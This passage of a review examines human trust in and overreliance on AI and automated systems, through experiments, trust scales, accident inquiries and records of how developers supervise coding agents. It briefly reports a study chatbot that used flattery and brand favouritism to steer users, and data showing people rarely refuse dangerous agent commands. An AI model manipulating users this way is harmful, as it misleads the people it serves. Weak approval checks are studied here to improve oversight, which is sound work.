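Contradictions were another useful clue. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, so other features of the questions might explain part of the gap. In the later experiment by Chen and colleagues, people also agreed less with inconsistent answers.

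### Why explanations persuade without helping

An explanation can improve decisions only if it convinces people more when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Theta's explanations did not do this. When participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7, responses with an explanation but no sources scored 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. A language model can write a fluent case for either side of a yes-or-no question, and a reader who does not know the subject can judge that case by little except how good it sounds.

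Explanations may raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that people's accuracy was 49.8% when they saw only the AI's answer and 48.8% when they also saw an explanation, while their confidence rose. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Here people can give a reason for their trust, but it is a poor test of whether the answer is right.

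Some explanations do reduce overreliance. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. In five studies with 731 participants, overreliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. On this view, many explanations fail because reading and testing them takes nearly as much work as solving the problem. An explanation that marks a path through a maze is useful because people can quickly see whether the path crosses a wall.

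Lumbroso cites a 2023 study by Valerie Chen and colleagues that found a similar contrast. Showing people how much each feature counted towards a prediction increased their reliance without improving their decisions, while showing them examples to compare with the case in front of them helped them decide better. Both findings fit the results for sources, since a source, like an example, gives people something outside the explanation to check it against.

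### Warnings and expressions of doubt

Designers can also give people reasons to distrust an answer. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier research found that expressing uncertainty can reduce reliance on language models. Kim and colleagues add that only some ways of expressing it help people rely on the right answers. Someone who follows all 100 answers from the system that is right 80 times scores 80. If a vague disclaimer makes this user reject ten answers at random, they lose eight right answers and avoid two wrong ones on average, which lowers the score to 74. A warning attached to ten of the wrong answers could raise it to 90.

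*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings of the second kind on 150 people. Participants talked to a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand, to steer their choices. They followed its steered recommendations 72% of the time without help, and 54% of the time when a separate program warned them about suspicious messages as they appeared. For example, half of the unaided participants chose a more expensive hotel with lower ratings, compared with 13% of those who got the warnings.

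The warnings did not make people better at spotting manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never marked any message as manipulative. Those who were warned could have cited the warning as a reason for doubt, but few identified what was wrong with the chatbot's message. The study also counted only recommendations that were meant to mislead, so a warning that also put people off good advice would have scored just as highly.

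Explaining why an AI is uncertain seems to have little effect on people's confidence or reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people who read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. Average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 in all three groups, and reported reliance did not differ significantly either. Participants were more confident when the AI was more certain, so they did notice how certain it was.

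### Making people decide first

A different approach is to make people think before they can rely on the machine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported the best-known early test in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the advice.

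When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people given one of the three methods that forced them to think or wait. Overall accuracy in finding the ingredient was almost the same, at 56% and 57%, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67%. Even with forcing, people did worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI, finding the ingredient 27% of the time compared with 49%.

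Later results have been less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog*, some participants had to write a response to each warning. They followed 63% of the steered recommendations, which was not significantly better than with no warning. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which forcing people to think did not counter biased advice from an AI. In *Adjust for Trust*, asking people to rate their trust had little effect, changing overreliance from 37.2% to 34.8%. For Saariluoma and colleagues, rational trust begins with asking why one trusts a thing, and people can give a rating without looking for reasons.

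The strongest recent test of having people decide before they see an AI's answer is *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 American doctors. The doctors worked through difficult cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its assessment with theirs. One group could consult the AI from the start and scored 85%. The other group wrote down its own answers first and scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The difference between the groups' final scores was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

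Doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the researchers noticed in the transcripts that the answers appeared to influence its analysis. The second opinion was therefore not fully independent, and the trial may understate what deciding first could achieve. The researchers also scored the quality of whole answers and did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial cannot show which order protects doctors better when the AI is wrong.

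*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found more support for having people do the work themselves before they consult the AI. Experts who scored sleep recordings gained the most accuracy on some clinical measures when they used the AI to check work they had already done. Many still preferred to have it from the start because it made them faster and more confident.

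### Why one visible error can cost a good system its users

People can also react too strongly to evidence against a machine. In three experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), students used an automated aid to search pictures of terrain for a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. Telling them why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust and reliance, even when that trust was unwarranted. Explanations were therefore already persuasive in much simpler machines than the language models Kim and colleagues studied.

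In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* reports that people avoid an algorithm's advice after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave this reaction its usual name, "algorithm aversion", in 2015. People who react this way may turn to a human adviser even if the AI usually does better, according to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*.

People who give up on an automated system after its first mistake can end up with more errors. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 answers. A user who then goes back to a colleague who is right 85% of the time will face three times as many errors.

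A single mistake is still evidence, and how much it should change a user's trust depends on what they believed before. It refutes the belief that the machine is perfect, but hardly changes a reasonable estimate of its error rate. The psychologists Everett and colleagues report that trust falls especially fast when a machine fails at something people consider easy. That reaction is partly rational. If a program fails at a task the user thought was safe, the user was wrong about which answers need checking, and it makes sense to check more widely until they know better. It makes less sense to conclude that the program is also worse at hard tasks, where it may have a long record of success.

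Algorithm aversion also depends on people noticing the error. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant. In the last round, the researchers replaced a helpful assistant with one that gave false answers, without telling the participants. Participants mostly accepted the false answers, and accuracy fell to about 20% when they had not watched the relevant part of the video. Skipping that part saved them time but left them no way to notice the mistakes that might have put them off the assistant.

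### Experts, high stakes and months of use

Most of these experiments tested members of the public on questions outside their expertise. Experts can check advice against their own knowledge, but this can lead them to rely on it too little or too much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access made little use of a strong model. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, pathologists moved on average about halfway from their own estimate towards the AI's, and further under time pressure. These averages don't show how often the experts changed their answers when they should have.

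Stakes are harder to study, because researchers cannot let people come to serious harm. Li and Steyvers, for example, paid one cent for each correct judgment. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that payment affected overreliance. But in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points, and raising the stakes did not significantly change that.

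Real emergencies also leave little time to think. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants made medical decisions against a countdown. They changed their initial answer in only 3 of the 71 cases where they saw a wrong recommendation. Deciding early seems to have protected them from bad advice, but 26 of those initial answers were wrong too.

The experiments were also short. The median session lasted about 15 minutes in Kim and colleagues' study and 9 minutes in Li and Steyvers's, and the doctors in *From Tool to Teammate* had only an hour. Over months, people might learn where a system fails, as Li and Steyvers's participants did, but only if they find out which answers were wrong. They might also stop opening sources after a few hundred good answers. That could be a rational response to a good record, but it would make them less likely to notice if the system got worse.

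## What questionnaires and surveys of trust measure

Experiments can show whether people take a machine's advice, but seldom why. To learn what people think of a machine, researchers usually have them rate statements about it, then average the ratings into a trust score. The score's meaning depends on which statements were rated.

### One score for reliability and integrity

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published one of the most widely used questionnaires, the trust in automation scale, in 2000. Its 12 statements include "The system is reliable", which is about performance trust, and "The system has integrity", which sounds like moral trust, but all 12 count towards a single score. Some respondents may also read "integrity" in the engineering sense, as in a bridge's structural integrity, and researchers cannot tell from the score who did.

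Everett and colleagues compare 12 scales. Six have items on both performance and morality, but two of these, including Jian's, don't have separate subscales for them. The other six leave morality out. Two studies that report "trust" may therefore have measured different things, and they can reach opposite results without contradicting each other.

Malle and Ullman designed their Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust to measure the two kinds of trust separately. They began with 62 words from dictionaries, earlier scales and the research literature, and asked people online to judge whether each word related more to capacity or to personal trust. The first version has 16 items, four each for being reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. A later version has 20 items, which cover reliability, competence, ethics and two added dimensions, transparency and benevolence.

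Respondents can also mark any item "Does Not Fit" instead of rating it. This lets them say that a word like "sincere" does not apply to robots, as Ryan would, whereas the lowest rating may mean that they think the robot is insincere. Malle and Ullman report that people choose "Does Not Fit" more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items. So at least some people decline to rate a machine as honest or dishonest when they have the option.

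The "Does Not Fit" option makes averages harder to interpret, though. If 70 of 100 people choose it for the moral items and the other 30 give high ratings, the average moral trust is high but describes only those 30. Researchers need to report both the average and the share of people who chose "Does Not Fit."

*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) raises a different doubt because of how its measure was validated. People read a sentence about a robot's behaviour and rated the robot, then rated it again after receiving new information. This is good evidence that the ratings respond to descriptions, but weaker evidence about how the measure would work with people who share a warehouse with the robot.

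### Two people with the same score

The Human-Computer Trust Scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover the system's competence, its benevolence, the risk of using it, and the protection that law and technology provide. Researchers reverse the risk ratings, so that a high number means low risk, and then average all nine ratings.

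Suppose Ines and Tom both use a chatbot for tax advice. Ines thinks it is excellent at tax but doubts that it acts in her interest. Tom thinks it makes a lot of mistakes but means well.

| Part of the scale | Number of statements | Ines's average | Tom's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Low risk | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Legal and technological protection | 2 | 3 | 4 |
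| Overall score | 9 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

A test showing that a third of the chatbot's tax answers were wrong would make Ines reconsider her opinion but confirm Tom's. News that the maker takes commission from the accountants it recommends would surprise Tom more. A designer who sees only the score of 3.33 cannot tell which of these facts users need to hear. The score also gives benevolence more weight than competence, because three statements cover benevolence and only two cover competence. It also mixes trust in the chatbot with trust in the government that regulates it.

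Beltrão and colleagues recommend that the scale's users look at its four parts separately. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), a study of how people judge human experts, likewise treats expertise, integrity and benevolence as separate results and warns against reading a change in one of them as a change in trust as a whole.

### A guideline for reading the scores

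In April 2026, Beltrão and colleagues published a guideline for interpreting overall scores on the Human-Computer Trust Scale. A score of up to 2.30 indicates undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 adequate trust, and 3.61 or more overtrust.

They based these ranges on online surveys of 938 people, who watched a short video about either police facial recognition or paying by face. The participants rated the nine statements and then picked one of seven phrases, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". Scores for neighbouring phrases did not always differ clearly, so the researchers merged the seven into four groups. The most distrustful group averaged 1.98 in one study and 2.28 in the other, and the most trusting group averaged about 3.7 in both. The researchers treated these two groups as signs of undertrust and overtrust, and used the margins of error around the averages to set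 the limits.

The ranges therefore compare people's ratings with people's own descriptions of their trust. They don't take into account how well the systems worked, and the participants had not used the systems for the study. If the makers of the payment system halved its error rate, 3.61 would still count as overtrust. Beltrão and colleagues also describe very low trust as a possible sign of problems with the system, but low trust in a system with problems may be well calibrated.

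The guideline was modeled on a similar one for the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire on how easy a product is to use. If most users find a program easy, that is strong evidence that it is, but a program that most users find trustworthy still has to be tested. This difference explains much of what goes wrong.

A pocket calculator, which most people are right to trust completely, is a useful test of the ranges. A sensible user gives it 5 for competence and for low risk, and 3 for legal protection. The statements about benevolence, such as whether it will act in the user's best interest, hardly apply, so two users who think exactly the same of the calculator may answer them differently. One who strongly disagrees with them scores 3.22, which is "adequate", while one who chooses the middle answer scores 3.89, which is "overtrust".

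Beltrão and colleagues call the ranges a starting point, not a norm. They acknowledge that setting the ranges involved considerable subjective judgment, that they studied only two rather similar technologies, and that further research should check whether the "adequate" range reflects appropriate trust. With those limits in mind, the guideline may help a design team notice an unusual score, but the method does not justify the label "overtrust".

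### Surveys of trust in AI

The largest recent survey is a 2025 global study by Gillespie and colleagues, with 48,340 respondents. According to Everett and colleagues, almost half said they were willing to trust AI overall, and people trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. Everett and colleagues conclude that the question has to be which AI people trust, and what they trust it to do. The healthcare and generative AI categories also overlap, since people now ask general-purpose chatbots about their symptoms.

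Readers cannot judge whether "almost half" is too low or too high without evidence about which systems respondents had in mind, because someone thinking of a route planner would have answered the same question as someone thinking of an armed drone.

Claessens and Everett (2026) compared 20 AI systems and found that people's ratings of both performance and morality correlated with their overall trust. Performance had the stronger correlation for systems such as Google Maps, and morality did for others such as autonomous killer drones. This does not prove that people reason from these qualities to trust, but it does mean that no fixed mix of statements suits every system. A scale without moral items would miss many of people's objections to armed drones, while many such items would mostly add noise to a study of route planners.

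Armed drones also show how the two kinds of trust can conflict. They might be more efficient than soldiers, but Everett and colleagues cite research in which people strongly distrusted them, largely because they saw the drones as less moral. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) points out that a simple question about trust hides such conflicts, and that morality and law sometimes call for holding fire in war. A commander might therefore trust a weapon to hit its target but not to hold fire when it should.

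Comparisons between countries are harder. One review that Everett and colleagues describe put average trust in AI, on a scale of 0 to 100, at 47 in Spain and 80 in Malaysia. Some of that gap may come from who answered, from local habits in using rating scales, or from statements that mean different things in different places. Translation alone can change a statement's meaning. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, note that the usual Yoruba word for trust, "gbekele", means dependability, while the Tswana word "tshepa" means an expectation that others will behave responsibly. Yoruba speakers may therefore be rating something close to performance trust, and Tswana speakers something closer to moral trust.

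### How people describe their grounds

Interviews let people give their reasons. For *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* (2024), Sheir, Manzini and colleagues interviewed developers, users and others in 2021 and 2022 about robots that adapt as they work: delivery drones, soft grippers for warehouses, and a swarm of small robots that stores coats in a cloakroom. They sorted the answers into five kinds.

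- **Rational:** the machine has worked before, or the person understands how it works. One user trusted a car to start tomorrow because it always had.
- **Affective:** it gives the person a good or bad feeling. A developer remarked that soothing voices can make people trust an assistant without knowing where their data goes.
- **Credentialist:** the seller or operator has a good name.
- **Norms-based:** people expect the usual rules to apply, as when a theatre looks after its customers' coats.
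- **Relational:** an identifiable person or company will answer for what goes wrong.

These kinds of trust differ from intuitive and rational trust as Saariluoma and colleagues use the terms. A company's good reputation is a rational ground for trust if someone has checked what it is based on, and so is an expectation about how theatres behave. Even the rational kind here includes the car owner's reasoning that "it worked yesterday", which Sheir and colleagues call naïve when it isn't based on any understanding of the machine.

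The interviewees spoke most about norms and relationships, and accountability stood out. One would accept the cloakroom robots if the operator promised to replace any lost coat within ten days, and explained, "I'm not trusting the robots; I'm trusting the human operator". In the terms of Coleman's rule, the promise reduces the loss L but doesn't change the robots' success rate p. That is a good reason to hand over a coat, but a promise of compensation would be a poor reason to trust a drone not to fall on somebody.

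The same fact could also lead people to opposite conclusions. A developer trusted the robots more than a human attendant because robots have no wish to go through anyone's pockets. A user was uneasy about a drone because it was unclear whether it wanted anything. A trust scale would record different scores for the two but not the reasoning behind them.

The sample was small, British and 80% male. How often people mention accountability is also only a rough guide to how much it influences them, particularly when the interviewer has asked about ethical concerns.

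Amugongo and colleagues surveyed 157 people who grew up in 25 African countries and who work with AI, study it or have a similar interest in it. The respondents trusted AI more for uses such as weather forecasting and industry than for finance, government, hiring and crime, where it would need personal data. When asked what trust means to them, many combined reliability with honesty, respect and goodwill. One called it "reciprocity, a two-way relation", which none of the scales described so far would measure. The question came at the end of a long questionnaire that had already used words such as "reliability" and "accountability", so some respondents may have repeated them. The question also did not mention AI, and a few respondents explicitly distinguished trust in people from trust in things.

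Trust in medical AI varied with where respondents lived. Of the 111 living in Africa, 76 trusted it when a local doctor or national hospital used it, compared with 16 of the 46 living elsewhere. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that respondents abroad may know more about racial bias in medicine where they live, and that those who stayed at home may think of "my local doctor" as someone they have known for a long time. Both groups could be right about the care they actually receive. The researchers call questionnaires "weak instruments" for studying the many ways people come to trust.

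### Why a score cannot show that trust is rational

Whether trust is rational depends on the person's reasons, which a questionnaire rating does not record. Someone who has read a system's test record and someone who likes its voice can both strongly agree that the system "performs the task accurately".

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) introduces a scale for both "rational" and "relational" aspects of trust. Rational trust here seems to concern what a system can do for its users, rather than social and emotional ties. That is closer to performance trust, which can rest on a hunch about how well the system performs.

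Some scales give higher scores for trust without evidence. Two of the scales Everett and colleagues compare have a "faith" section, in which people can agree that they believe the system even when they are unsure whether it is right. Agreeing raises the score, just as agreeing that the system is reliable does. A person who trusts blindly can therefore score higher than one who trusts only what has been tested. A 30-item scale in the same comparison has a section on vigilance, with statements such as "I am careful when using" the system, which is closer to what rational trust requires.

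*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) proposes measuring distrust separately from trust. It argues that people avoid overtrust by finding reasons not to rely on a system, which is more than lacking the willingness to rely on it. On a single scale from distrust to trust, someone who knows nothing about a program and someone who knows its strengths and weaknesses well may both score in the middle. Separate scores for trust and distrust would distinguish these two people, but would not show whether the second person's reasons were good.

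To judge whether trust is warranted, researchers also need facts about the system. They could ask people how many of a system's next 100 answers they expect to be right, and why, then count how many are. Someone who expects 95 from a system that gets 80 right trusts it too much, and their stated reason may show how that happened. Malle and Ullman grant that a single question may be enough if it specifies what the person trusts the system to do. The method suits a translation program better than an armed drone, because there is no answer key for scoring a drone's moral failures.

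### Whether to stop measuring trust

*Enough With Trust!*, a 2026 paper by Patricia Kahr and Abraham Bernstein, argues that research on AI-supported decisions should move beyond trust. According to the University of Zurich's *Paper accepted at AlpCHI'26*, the paper objects that researchers measure trust, and designers try to increase it, by default. It criticises this work's methods, the way people interpret the results and the narrow view of a successful interaction. It also proposes frameworks that better capture what responsible and meaningful collaboration requires.

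Much of the evidence supports them. People can report more trust in a system without taking more of its advice, and greater trust is not an improvement if the system does not deserve it. A design team that wants to help people make better decisions should therefore measure the decisions they make.

Measuring trust by behaviour also has problems. In the "trust game", one player sends money to another, who chooses how much to return. Some researchers have adapted the game by replacing the second player with an AI. As Everett and colleagues observe, an AI is unlikely to value money as people do, so it is unclear what the sender is trusting it with. Records of use can also mislead, because employees may have to use a program that they think is dangerous, and management will learn this only by asking them.

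Everett and colleagues defend the concept because people do think about AI in terms of trust, even if philosophers are right that this is a mistake. Sheir and colleagues consider it impractical to forbid the word. These points justify studying trust, but not using a trust score to measure success. Kahr and Bernstein's case is strongest against that practice.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) instead distinguishes between well-specified problems, for which it accepts trust calibration as a useful aim, and the open-ended ones for which people increasingly use AI, where it finds that aim limiting. A customs form is right or wrong, so a clerk's trust in a program that handles such forms can match the program's accuracy. A person who discusses with a chatbot whether to take a job abroad has no correct answer to check against, and may gain most from finding out what is uncertain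 about the choice. Even so, that conversation will include claims about visas, taxes and rents, and it still matters whether the person believes those claims more than the chatbot's record justifies.

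## Supervising automated systems: accidents, records of use and the law

People who fill in a questionnaire lose nothing by trusting the wrong system, but ships' officers, drivers and courts can do great harm by doing so. Official reports have reconstructed what some of them trusted and why. AI developers also now publish records of how people supervise machines on ordinary days, which investigators rarely see.

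### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a sandbank near Nantucket Island in Massachusetts. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles from there. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began about an hour after departure, when the cable to the GPS antenna came loose.

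Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. This method does not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but a different company had made the autopilot and had not programmed it to read that mark. For more than 34 hours, the bridge's map display showed the ship following its planned route while the wind and sea carried it west.

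The officers trusted the map display because the navigation system had been accurate for three and a half years and they thought GPS was better than their other instruments. Their trust was therefore rational in the sense of Saariluoma and colleagues, but the system's record of accuracy came from times when its receiver had satellite signals.

The receiver's warning was a one-second chirp and a few small letters on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The officers knew what the letters meant, but every hour they copied the coordinates from that screen onto a paper chart, apparently without noticing the letters beside them. They relied instead on an alarm that had sounded during earlier GPS problems. That alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed data, the two positions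 agreed and the alarm stayed silent. Plotting the GPS coordinates on paper was no better as a check, because it only copied the error.

Independent evidence was available:

- A second receiver, which used radio stations on land, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers that afternoon and found them a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks.
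- The depth alarm was still on its harbour setting of zero. At the usual three metres, it might have warned the crew up to 40 minutes before the grounding.
- The second officer never saw a buoy that he should have passed. He told the captain that he had seen it, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".
- Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the traffic lanes could not normally see, and then blue and white water ahead. The second officer took no action.

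Cross-checking two receivers takes a few minutes, and it was worth doing even after a long record of success. Suppose the ship had made one voyage a week for three and a half years, or 182 voyages, without a failure of this kind. By the same reasoning as for the customs program, that record cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as one voyage in 61. If each failure cost $7 million, the average loss at that rate would be about $114,000 a voyage.

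### Cars sold with "Autopilot"

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. In May 2016 a driver near Williston, Florida, died when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a lorry crossing the highway. In 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for inattention due to overreliance on automation. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

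He had some grounds for his trust. A few weeks earlier he had posted a video crediting Autopilot with avoiding a collision with another lorry. But Tesla had not designed the system to deal reliably with traffic crossing its path, and stated in the manual that automatic steering was for roads without such traffic. The car still let him use it on other roads, which the board counted as a contributing cause.

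The driver who died in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 had much better evidence of a fault. He had told his family that on earlier trips the car had steered towards the highway barrier where it later crashed. The board's 2020 report concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. Like the smoker who knows the health facts, he may have known about the fault without acting on it. He may also have trusted himself to notice in time.

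The name "Autopilot" may have encouraged too much trust. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked more than 2,000 American drivers about five driver-assistance systems, giving only their names. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. In the experiment by Dorsch and Deroy, calling AI "trustworthy" or "reliable" made little difference, but "Autopilot" is more specific because it suggests that the car can drive itself.

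American authorities have increasingly held Tesla partly responsible for this kind of trust. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company one-third to blame for a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone and his car killed a young woman. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had used misleading marketing for its driver assistance. In February 2026 the department dropped its threat to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars, after the company stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state.

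### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999 the British Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases connected with Horizon, and the Post Office itself had brought most of the prosecutions. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in the software could cause false shortfalls and that the original version was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash most of the rest.

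The Post Office and the courts trusted Horizon's records partly because English law presumed that computers worked properly. Until 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it served no useful purpose. Courts then fell back on an older presumption that a machine was in working order unless there was evidence to the contrary.

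A defendant could in principle produce such evidence, but Fujitsu held the records of known errors, and a subpostmaster had little chance of finding a software fault from a shop. The presumption therefore put the burden of proving a fault on the person least able to prove it. Checking Fujitsu's error records, or taking seriously the many subpostmasters who reported shortfalls they could not explain, would have shown that the trust was misplaced.

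Horizon handled most transactions correctly, but that was a poor reason to trust the shortfalls it reported. Suppose 12,000 branches draw up accounts every month, and the software wrongly reports a shortfall in one account out of 10,000. It is then right 99.99% of the time and still produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If 20 real thefts a year also show up as shortfalls, about 42% of all shortfalls are false. A court needs to know how often reported shortfalls are real, which can be far less often than the system is right overall.

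The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption in January 2025. It was wary of requiring proof for every text message and breath test. A sensible rule could treat breath-testing devices differently from large accounting systems, because the devices go through official approval and regular calibration, so test records support the presumption. A party relying on a large accounting system could at least have to disclose the system's known faults.

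### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study cases in which something failed, so their reports cannot show how common overreliance is or how often it causes harm. Suppose officers had skipped the cross-check on nine out of ten ships that ran aground. If officers also skipped it on nine out of ten safe voyages, skipping it would not distinguish the ships that ran aground from the others. The same limitation applies to a study cited by the NTSB, in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 of 100 marine casualties.

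Underreliance is also largely missing from these reports, because nobody opens an inquiry into a captain who wasted an hour checking a working instrument or a driver who switched off a system that would have prevented a crash. Hindsight is a problem too, because red lights on the horizon look like an obvious clue to anyone who knows the ship was about to run aground.

A single case can still show how a failure happened. The depth alarm and the land-based receiver did not depend on the GPS, so they could have exposed its error. That is true however many other ships arrived safely. But researchers need records of ordinary use to find out how people usually supervise machines.

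### How people supervise coding agents

Many software developers now leave large records of this kind by using coding agents, which are AI models that edit files and run commands on their own, often after asking for permission. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed use of its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

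Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, from new users approving each step in advance to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when it needs correcting. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions does not prove that experienced users are watching closely. Users who have turned approvals off can no longer refuse an unwanted action in advance and must interrupt to stop it, so interruptions could rise even if people paid no more attention than before. People who had bad experiences early on may also have stopped using Claude Code before they reached 750 sessions.

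People seem to interrupt mostly to keep the work on track. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

More recent figures on approvals are less reassuring. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

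Anthropic published these results to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people check badly. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and they might have been more careful with their employer's database. Those who got through more than 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start, which could explain part of the decline. Even so, 13.6% is very low for professionals who knew they were being evaluated.

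*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code can miss the harm these actions do, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

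### Earned trust or habit?

An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show that people have stopped paying attention. Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous.

| | Attentive developer | Habitual developer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused, out of 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 990 | 21 | 29 |
| Requests approved in total | 970 | 970 |

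Both supervisors approve 97% of requests, so the only difference between them is the share of dangerous requests they refuse. Usage records rarely show this share, because nobody has labelled every request as safe or dangerous. Designers could measure it by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in people's real work, with their consent. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures.

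Another test is whether people check less only where the agent has done well. Someone whose trust the agent has earned might stop reading requests to run a familiar test program but still read every request to delete something. Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. That looks more like personal style than a judgment about where the agent is reliable, although some developers may have better agents or safer projects.

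Trust based on evidence should also respond to bad news. In the same survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The survey cannot show why, but heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Researchers would therefore need to follow the same people before and after an incident, or before and after a change in the agent's quality, as in the test Jacovi and colleagues proposed.

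There is some evidence for earned trust. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and reports that agents took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert in the task, compared with five for a novice. People with at least intermediate expertise also succeeded more often, in 28–33% of sessions by the strictest measure, compared with 15% for novices. When something went wrong, novices were much more likely to give up. So at least some of the people who let agents do more per instruction are also better at directing them. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, partly from what users asked the agent to verify, so the two ratings are not fully independent.

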